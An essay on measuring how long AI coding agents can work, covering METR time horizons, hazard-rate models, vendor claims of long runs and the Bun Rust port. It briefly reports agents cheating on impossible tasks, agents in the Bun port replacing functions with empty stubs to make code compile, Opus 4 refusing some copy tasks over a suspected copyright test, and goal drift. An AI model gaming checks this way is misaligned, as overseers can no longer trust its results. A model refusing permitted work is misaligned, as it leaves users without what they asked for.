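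These rates apply to tasks that can't be done honestly, not to Opus 4's ordinary work. But a long run gives an agent more chances to meet an obstacle it can't get past, such as a missing file or a broken test. If a run contains three such obstacles and the agent cheats at each independently at the rate Anthropic measured, the chance of at least one shortcut is 88% with a plain request (1 − 0.49³) and 47% with the instruction (1 − 0.81³). Later work may build on the shortcut, making the mistake harder to find.

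### What replaced these tests

Within a year, newer models had outgrown most of these tests. By the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic no longer listed METR's deduplication task among its autonomy tests. It kept the hard SWE-bench problems and the research suites, but its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, released in February, reported that the model had roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic used to rule out the ability to replace a researcher. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on LessWrong, reports that one experimental scaffold achieved a 427-fold speed-up on the kernel task. The pass mark was 100-fold, and the post equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

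Anthropic considered building longer tasks, but for Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on its impressions of the model and on a larger version of the staff survey. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the scaffolding improvements expected soon.

METR reviewed this evidence at Anthropic's invitation and thought it weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the wording of the most important question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level employee within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

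Five of the 16 at first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, and afterwards counted all 16 as believing that the model fell short. METR warned that people may feel pressure to change their answers in such a conversation, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it was given. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer.

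METR also objected that the survey's title and introduction said Anthropic would use it to decide on the safety level, and that one table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Based on its own trials with programmers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and letting staff answer with any percentage. It also suggested tracking indicators that might reveal faster AI progress earlier, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms and companies' spending on research.

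METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this judgment largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field. METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

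METR's tests are reaching the same limit. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the suite it had expanded the month before as "nearly saturated" and concluded that METR would have to design longer tasks.

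## Why an agent can run for hours and still fail shorter tasks

In METR's tests, Opus 4 succeeded less often on longer tasks, but the tests don't show why. The reason affects how surprising the Rakuten run is. If an agent risks failure at every moment, it needs a lot of luck to finish a seven-hour task. If it fails mainly on tasks that contain some part it can't do, it could quite easily finish a long task that has no such part.

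### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same pattern as radioactive decay:

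p = (1/2)^(t / h)

As in METR's formula, p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The agent's half-life, h, equals METR's 50% time horizon.

Ord reasoned that a task is a chain of smaller tasks, and the agent has to get all of them right. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

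In Ord's model, Opus 4 has a half-life of 80 minutes, so a seven-hour task is 5.25 half-lives long and Opus 4 would complete about 3% of such tasks. METR's curve gives about 16%. If ten companies had each tried a different seven-hour task, the chance of at least one success would be 23% on Ord's model and 83% on METR's curve. The Rakuten run would therefore be much more surprising if Ord was right.

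Ord plotted his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred his because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. But his model, which assumes a constant hazard, also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR measured a quarter or less, so success falls more gradually with task length than his model predicts.

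Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, whose parameter k lets the hazard change as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, with most around 0.6. For an 80-minute horizon and a k of 0.6, the Weibull curve gives a 15% chance of completing a seven-hour task, almost the same as METR's estimate.

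METR's curve fits the data better than the Weibull curve, so 16% is a better estimate than 3%, but the difference in fit is small. The two curves also give very different estimates for very short tasks. Ord noted that the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### Whether the risk falls during a task

A falling hazard in METR's data doesn't show that an agent is less likely to fail in the next hour once it has worked through the first few, because the hazard can also fall when some tasks are easier for the agent than others of the same length.

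Suppose an agent's hazard stays constant throughout each task, but its half-life is 35 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. It would succeed at 50% of 80-minute tasks and 15% of seven-hour tasks, very close to METR's figures for Opus 4. The combined curve flattens because nearly all the agent's successes on long tasks are on the easier half, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it goes on.

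Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that many of the curves METR fits are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises during each task, so better measurements of the same kind wouldn't show which of these happens.

If chance decides whether an agent fails, repeated runs of the same task will often have different results, but if the task decides, they will mostly have the same result. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on which task it gets.

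Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate k again, this time for the risk within a task. For Opus 4, the estimate of 1/k was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.07. A value of 1 means the risk of failure stays constant during a task, and a lower value means it rises. The estimate therefore suggests that the risk rises somewhat, but the data are also compatible with a constant risk. No model in Zhao's main analyses had an interval entirely above 1, so those analyses contain no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go.

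These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. Zhao also points out that the risk may only appear to rise because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Either way, an agent's success over seven hours isn't a reason to expect it to succeed for an eighth.

### A task may be as hard as its hardest part

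*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, offers a different reason why long tasks are harder. It treats the difficulty of a task as the difficulty of its hardest part. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include an especially difficult one.

This becomes a formula if the task draws one random number for each minute of its length and the model draws a fixed number of its own. The model succeeds if it draws the highest number. If the model draws 80 numbers and the task draws 420, the model's chance is 80 out of 500, or 16%. This formula is exactly METR's curve with a slope of 1. In the post's check of 14 models, the slopes from METR's code ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below 1. According to the post, noise in the human times would flatten the curves by about that much.

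This model fits well with the agreement between repeated runs, since a part that is too hard for the agent will stop it every time. It also helps explain the Rakuten run. If no part of Naruse's task was beyond Opus 4, its length alone needn't have been much of an obstacle.

As the post acknowledges, the hardest-part model leaves out failures on easy parts, and Ord's leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors. Ord replied that his model was a first-order approximation and that he expected a better one to beat it.

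### Catching mistakes

To see how much recovery matters, suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps and makes a mistake in 1% of them, or about 20 in all. It catches some of its mistakes and repairs them, and any mistake it misses ruins the result. Its chance of success is then

p = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

where e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors the agent catches, and n is the number of steps. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from measurements of Opus 4.

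| Share of errors caught | Chance that a 2,000-step run succeeds | Length of run that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 2 in a billion | About 70 steps |
| 90% | 14% | About 690 steps |
| 95% | 37% | About 1,390 steps |
| 99% | 82% | About 6,930 steps |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row. If it catches 99% of them instead of 90%, the length of run it can complete successfully half the time becomes ten times longer. The difference is small on short jobs. Over 40 steps, its success rate would rise only from 96% to 99.6%.

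In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the general formula behind the last column and tested how many steps real models can carry out in one go. They gave each model a list that assigned a number to every word, then named a series of words and asked for the sum of their numbers. Claude Sonnet 4, released with Opus 4, could add up the numbers for up to 432 words with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

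If Sonnet 4's error rate was constant, it made one uncorrected mistake in about 1,900 steps. At that rate, it would complete 2,000 steps without one about 36% of the time, close to the 95% row of the table. But each step only involved looking up a number and adding it. A step in a programming task can be much harder, though a programming agent can run its code to check whether it works.

An agent that checks its work only by rereading it is likely to miss many errors, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also hide it. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their own answers gave limited help and didn't remove all of the decline over a long run. A test is more useful because its result doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the code. If the agent has confused two lists of numbers, the code may look fine to it, but the output will still be wrong.

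A reference implementation, an existing correct version of the program, is better still because the agent can try any input and compare the results. Ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Naruse's vLLM task had a reference method, which may explain the seven-hour run better than any general property of Opus 4.

Tests can't catch mistakes in things they don't measure, such as speed or the handling of unusual inputs. If one mistake in ten is of this kind, the tests can catch at most 90% of the agent's mistakes, however often it runs them. In the example above, its chance of a fully correct result would be at most 14%, even if every test passed.

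Kwa and colleagues read records of failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, or where they had to look for information. Opus 4's time horizon of 80 to 100 minutes is an average over tasks with better and worse feedback. It could be much longer on tasks with unusually good feedback and much shorter on tasks without it.

### Work that splits into parts

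Some long jobs are many short ones, like the thousand one-hour maths problems in METR's rule. METR applies the same rule to searching ten million words for hidden details, because many people could share the work. Its example of a single long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

An agent with a short horizon can therefore do a large amount of separable work. Suppose a seven-hour job consists of 42 independent edits that would each take a person ten minutes. METR's curve gives Opus 4 an 89% chance on each, so about 37 would succeed. If each edit has its own test, the agent can retry the other five or leave them for a person. In METR's repeated runs, an agent that fails a task once usually fails it every time, which suggests that retries would often fail. The job is still useful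 with 37 of 42 edits finished, but in a connected task one mistake can spoil all the work after it.

How far a refactor splits up this way depends on the change. Renaming a function that 300 files use is almost completely separable, since each edit is simple and the program's tests will usually fail if the agent misses one. Changing how a program stores its data is much less separable. Someone has to choose the new format first, and if the choice is bad, the agent may not find out until the two-hundredth file.

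Many refactors begin with a decision like that, followed by hours of routine editing. The decision might take an engineer an hour and is the part most likely to go wrong. The editing takes up most of the run time but adds relatively little difficulty if the tests are good. An agent could therefore work on a refactor all day without doing anything METR would count as a day-long task.

The work in Naruse's session was probably harder to split into independent tasks than Anthropic's word "refactor" suggests, because he asked for one new method whose parts had to work together. His later plan to divide an update among 24 parallel sessions is a better example of work that can be split.

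### Why run time is a poor guide to difficulty

A short run doesn't show that a task was easy, since agents are usually several times faster than people. According to METR, this is largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up fewer things.

A long run also doesn't show that the task was hard. The agent may have been waiting for tests or stuck, as Claude often was in Pokémon. Recovering from mistakes also takes time, so when two agents do the same task, the longer run is a sign of a weaker agent. In the 2,000-step example, an agent that notices a mistake 300 steps later and redoes the work runs longer than one that gets it right the first time.

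The longest runs will probably include many failures, because an agent that succeeds stops when it has finished, while one that can't solve the problem may continue until it reaches a limit.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, which can take people more than 30 hours. Each run ended after 500 steps because letting the agents play longer produced very little additional progress.

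Human time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty either. One of the main researchers behind METR's paper cites a result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, but it was unrelated to how often the models succeeded. He wrote that he still didn't know why.

### What happens as the history grows

The calculation above assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 1,900 as at step 19. Several experiments suggest it isn't, because the text of its earlier work builds up in the context window and can affect what it does next.

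Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is one of the few such studies that include Opus 4. Chroma, which makes software for retrieving text, gave 18 models questions about long chat histories. Each model answered them once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the 300 or so relevant tokens. Every model did better on the short version, and the gap was widest for the Claude models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often replied that the history didn't contain the answer when it did.

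The full histories would have filled only a little over half of Opus 4's context window, so an agent can overlook information well before the scaffold has to delete anything. Saying "I can't find it" is at least safer than inventing an answer, and the Claude models invented answers less often than the others in a related test. An agent that can't find an earlier result can work it out again, although this makes the run longer.

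In another test, the models had to copy lists of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except for one. Opus 4's accuracy fell more slowly with length than that of the other Claude models. It was also the only Claude model that refused any attempts, 2.89% of them. In one case, it thought the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. A refusal like that is a minor problem in a chat but could stall an unattended run.

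Chroma has a commercial interest in these results, which favor retrieving a few relevant passages over giving a model everything. However, it published its code, and independent researchers found similar problems in agents. Phan and colleagues kept each game's whole history in the context window, where it could exceed 100,000 tokens. Models walked in circles or hallucinated that they had picked up objects. In one game, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just used.

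Phan and colleagues didn't list Opus 4 among their main results, but they tested its successor, Opus 4.1. It got through 33.9% of the games on average, and 68% when it also received the official hint booklets. Sonnet 4 scored 24.7% without the hints and 57.2% with them. The hints made the context longer, so they should have helped much less if memory had been the main problem. Not knowing what to try next seems to have held the models back at least as much as forgetting.

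An agent's own mistakes can also make it less reliable. Sinha and colleagues repeated their adding task with one word per turn, so that each model could see its earlier totals. Even the best of the smaller models they tested, which almost never got the first step wrong, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. To find out why, they planted wrong totals in the history. The more mistakes they planted, the more the model made at turn 100. Much larger models coped well with a long history but still copied the mistakes in it.

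Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Opus 4 can reason this way, so it may be much less vulnerable than the models that answered immediately. Deleting the earlier turns also helped those models. A scaffold that drops or condenses old text may therefore do some good by removing old mistakes, even though it also removes useful information. This could be one reason Backlund and Petersson found little connection between a full context window and the collapse of their vending businesses.

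Condensing an agent's history doesn't help if the summary contains a mistake. An agent that has wrongly written "the data layout is correct" in its memory file may never check the layout again, and the text that would have shown the error is no longer in its history.

A long run can also go wrong if the agent starts to pursue a different goal. Arike and colleagues studied this "goal drift" in agents trading simulated stocks (*Technical Report*, 2025). All the agents drifted to some extent when they met competing objectives or after a long time working on an intermediate goal. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal for up to 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents were more likely to leave unsuitable stocks unsold than to make trades that went against their goal. That kind of drift is hard to spot in a log because the agent fails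 to act rather than taking a wrong action.

These models are older than Opus 4. In a follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents mostly kept to their goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. A company that switches to a better model halfway through a long project could run into the same problem if the new model starts from the old one's history.

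## Later claims of long runs, and what they imply for forecasts

Within six months of Opus 4's launch, Anthropic and OpenAI were both advertising much longer runs with newer models. METR measured those models too, and in both cases the difference between the advertised run and METR's figure was larger than the difference between Rakuten's seven hours and METR's hour and a half for Opus 4.

### Thirty hours, then 24

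Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. It wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". A customer quoted in the same post wrote that the model handles "30+ hours of autonomous coding". Anthropic again didn't list the tasks or say how many attempts there were. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, pointed out that the company hadn't provided specific details.

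According to Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which relayed a report from The Verge, the agent built a chat application similar to Slack, wrote about 11,000 lines of code and stopped when it had finished. That is about 370 lines an hour. At ten tokens a line, a model that writes 50 tokens a second could output the whole program in under 40 minutes. The agent must have spent nearly all of the 30 hours on other things, such as reasoning, testing, rewriting and waiting, in unknown proportions.

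Reporters treated the 30-hour figure as a measure of progress. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) called it "a big step up" from Opus 4's seven hours, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025) added that the agent had worked "with minimal oversight". But the two runs were different jobs, and someone had chosen to publicise each of them. Anthropic also released a memory tool and a feature for editing the context window on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, and wrote that they let agents run longer, so some of the extra hours may have come from better scaffolding.

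OpenAI followed on 19 November with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its coding agent Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) that it had seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. It went further than Anthropic by adding that the model will "ultimately deliver a successful result", but didn't report how often. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* that OpenAI shared no details of the work. OpenAI did show a trimmed, sped-up video of the model refactoring Codex's own open-source code.

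The next table lists these claims alongside the 50% time horizons that METR measured on its old suite of 170 tasks, the only suite on which it has published a figure for all three models.

| Model | Launch | Claimed run time | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Run time divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 7 hours | 86 minutes (44–144) | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | More than 30 hours | 122 minutes (59–252) | 15 |
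| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | More than 24 hours | 173 minutes (81–411) | 8 |

Claimed run times, measured in the agent's clock time, and horizons, measured in a person's, don't rise together, though the ratio between them isn't a useful measure. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the claimed run time more than quadrupled, while the horizon grew by about 40%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer horizon than Sonnet 4.5 but a shorter claimed run. The choice of task suite and testing software doesn't explain this. When METR ran Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks with its newer testing software, the estimated horizon rose only to 164 minutes.

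Readers could have made this comparison almost at once for the two later models, but they had to wait until July for Opus 4. METR added its estimate for Sonnet 4.5 to its website the day after launch, and its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on launch day.

### Whether more running time helps

OpenAI's long runs depend on compaction. When a session nears the limit of the context window, Codex condenses the history to what seems most important and continues in a fresh window. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work this way, so the size of the window no longer limits how long the agent can run.

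METR tested whether compaction would let the model finish longer tasks. It compared its usual scaffold with Codex and with a simple scaffold that compacts automatically, and both alternatives seemed to do worse. With Codex, the estimated horizon was below one hour. METR couldn't run all three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it suspected that Codex suits a different way of working and that its own compacting scaffold needed more refinement. The results are therefore preliminary, but they showed no sign that compaction lengthened the horizon.

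METR also gave the agent a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, 160 times what fits in Opus 4's context window. The agent mostly used the extra tokens sensibly, but those beyond five million made only a modest difference. An agent that hasn't solved one of these tasks by that point usually won't solve it by continuing.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR still published results less flattering than those in OpenAI's announcement, including an 80% time horizon of about half an hour.

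### The Bun port, a long project with a public record

In May 2026 Claude agents completed a much larger job than any of these, and outsiders can inspect much of it. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used the agents to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust while keeping its behaviour the same. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

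Sumner (2026) reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's original code had 535,496 lines and that porting it to Rust took 11 days. He isn't a neutral source, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. That model was more than a year newer than Opus 4, so the port is evidence about what makes long projects succeed, not about what Opus 4 could have done.

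Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Typically one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to repeat the writer's misunderstanding.

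According to Sumner's published hourly counts, the agents added roughly 796,000 lines on the first full day, and the final change came to about a million. None of the code worked yet. The remaining days went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the port.

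For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, agents he had asked to get the code to compile did so by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Sumner didn't count his interventions. The record has commits (saved changes) in the small hours of most nights, which suggests that the agents often worked without him, though he could have been at his desk.

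Anyone can still answer many questions that the Rakuten case study leaves open by checking the public record, which shows the code, when each change arrived and which tests failed along the way. Users found faults too, and Sumner lists 19 that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, with a comment saying it would be replaced later. More than a million automatic checks missed this fault, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit.

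In July, Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code to see whether Anthropic was using the port, as Sumner had written. It contained Bun 1.4.0, while the latest official release was 1.3.14, and he found this convincing. Outsiders cannot check Rakuten's vLLM code in a similar way. They still have to take Sumner's word for some claims about the port, including its cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and his estimate that it would have taken three engineers a year.

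Liu (2026) found that two bots had approved the pull request while the only human reviewer's response was still pending. He argued that nobody should run code in production that they don't understand, because when it breaks they won't know where to look. Sumner addressed this kind of worry in his post, saying that he had read much of the code side by side with the original, and that because the Rust version copies the Zig version's structure, anyone who understands one can follow the other. That is a reasonable answer for a port, but it wouldn't work for a new program, which has no familiar original.

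If three engineers would need a year, the port represents about 6,000 hours of human work, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 has a 6,000-hour time horizon. Most of the work was separable, since agents could translate files, fix compiler errors and repair tests in parallel, and METR doesn't count such work as one long task. The agents also had excellent feedback, because the old program showed what the new one should do. Sumner was most involved in the parts that needed a view of the whole, such as the translation rules and the order of the work.

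### How forecasters use time horizons

Forecasters who rely on METR's estimates plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, the best models fall roughly along a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. The wait until horizons reach some longer value is then

T = D × log₂(H / h)

where h is today's horizon, H is the longer one, and D is the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or a year.

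METR's trend line depends only on the best models available at each date. Opus 4 wasn't one of them, since o3 had come out a month earlier with a slightly longer time horizon on both suites. Someone using the trend in the summer of 2025 therefore had no reason to bring any forecast date forward because of Opus 4.

Seven hours is 420 minutes, about 4.2 times METR's latest time horizon estimate for Opus 4 (101 minutes), or about 2.06 doublings. Reading "seven hours" as a time horizon would be an error, though readers would have had a very strong reason to make it. How much calendar time the error represents depends on the doubling time, and METR has published three doubling times on its January 2026 suite, each for a different period. The table also gives the error for Sonnet 4.5, where 30 hours is 3.88 doublings above the measured 122 minutes.

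| Doubling time | Models it covers | Error from Opus 4's 7 hours | Error from Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 13 months | 25 months |

METR's estimate for Opus 4 has a 95% interval of 58 to 170 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, forecasts starting from the low and high ends are off by about 12 and six months, respectively.

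A mistake in the starting point moves every later date by the same amount. A forecaster who starts from 101 minutes in May 2025 and assumes a doubling every 131 days would predict that horizons will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in October 2027. Starting from seven hours would move that date to January 2027.

Using run times to calculate the doubling time would be even worse. The increase from seven hours in May to 30 in September is 2.1 doublings in 130 days, or one every 62 days, which is faster than any of METR's figures. Two months later the longest new claim was 24 hours, so the same method would show a decline in AI capability.

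### When measured horizons passed seven hours

Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was very probably the first model to pass seven hours on METR's measure. METR first put Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, and later at 5 hours 20 minutes on the larger suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which METR added to its page on 4 February.

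METR added Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February. It estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 11 hours 59 minutes the following month. Metavert ranks GPT-5.2 second, so GPT-5.3-Codex was presumably below GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also treats Opus 4.6 as the leading model on 20 March.

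February 2026 is nine months after Opus 4's launch, which is the delay that a doubling time of 131 days predicts. The match is partly luck, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above seven hours and has a large uncertainty.

One conclusion is that the launch claim misled people about the model. Anthropic said in general terms that Opus 4 could work for hours, but left out the conditions under which that was true. Anyone who read the figure as the length of task they could give the model overestimated it by a factor of about four, even if they accepted failure half the time. Later models would do better, but that was little help to companies buying Opus 4 in 2025.

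But the claim was also an early sign of what later models could do. On METR's curve, a model with an 80-minute horizon finishes about a sixth of seven-hour tasks, and a model with a seven-hour horizon finishes half. A rare success that a developer publishes today is therefore often something a model one or two generations later will do fairly regularly. People who dismissed the Rakuten run as pure marketing would have underestimated how soon agents could do such tasks half the time.

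The run didn't show how soon that would be, because the delay depends on the doubling time, which can't be worked out from one success. A 50% horizon also doesn't make long runs dependable. Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji still described tasks of several hours as a problem for the models before Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's claim came true first on METR's tests and, if Kaji is right, only later for Rakuten, the customer it was about.

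### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

The 30-hour claim for Sonnet 4.5 can't be checked the same way yet. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they would reach 30 hours in September 2026, but METR has no task longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours.

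To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and a very capable model fails few. METR illustrated the problem in November 2025 with an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its horizon on the old suite was only about ten hours, or 15 and a half without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. The larger suite has raised this ceiling, but not by enough to keep up with newer models.

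Near the ceiling, choices that hardly affect older models make a large difference. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways.

| Calculation | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the model's results improve but its horizon falls. Failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop steeply at the lengths where the model starts to fail often, which shortens the horizon.

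The fall in the last row comes almost entirely from a handful of public machine learning tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems. Even so, these few tasks account for almost five of the 12 hours.

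Errors in task length also tend to inflate the highest estimates, because the longest in a set of rough guesses are more likely to be too long than too short. METR tried to correct for this and got a horizon about 30% lower for the best models, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 60% reduction would put Opus 4.6 below five hours, so it isn't certain that the model passed seven.

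The estimate for Opus 4 is more reliable than these, but it isn't precise. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks in METR's data that are one to four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. The post also argues that because the topics of these tasks are public, a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

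### How much weight forecasters give them

In notes published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind METR's horizon estimates says he thinks many people overstate their precision. In his view, the long-run slope matters more than any single model's horizon, because a trend that runs from seconds to hours would still hold despite errors that make comparing two neighbouring models meaningless. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals around the estimates are too wide to separate even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart and, in the post's view, differed obviously in ability.

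Using the long-run slope, METR's original paper projected a horizon of 167 hours for 2030. Forecasts based on recent models reach that length much earlier. Metavert projects week-long tasks by late 2026 and month-long ones by mid-2027. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and doubling it every 131 days gives roughly the same dates. They depend on that 12-hour estimate, which could be several hours too high. Metavert also calls these "autonomous tasks", which could lead readers to confuse the horizon with run time, as happened after the Opus 4 launch.

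METR has also used horizons in safety forecasts, which aim to find an upper limit. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR combined a range of plausible growth rates with a range of plausible horizons and took a value near the top of the results, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering, such as an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, partly because agents usually do worse in real work than on benchmarks. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

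That forecast was about OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's don't test it directly, but they do show how quickly models can approach a worst case. METR's first published figure for Opus 4.6, three months later, was above the forecast's worst case, and the corrected figure was only an hour and a half below it.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, revisits predictions for 2026 that its author made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. By the following month, the author thought the ones about software engineering were already "much too conservative".

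The biggest disagreement is about whether the doubling time will stay the same. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the existing measurements fit several patterns of growth. Small differences between those patterns have large effects later. If horizons double every 131 days, they double ten times in about 3.6 years and grow a thousandfold. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into the same 3.6 years. If each takes 10% more, only about seven fit, and horizons grow some 150-fold.

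These percentages are only examples, but real forecasts are just as sensitive. According to METR, changing the one parameter that controls this acceleration in the AI Futures model, a well-known forecast of AI timelines, can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Neither Opus 4's results nor a report of a seven-hour run can narrow that range.

The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear, since most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR has no tasks in which an agent and a person work together over several exchanges, so its measurements can't show which.
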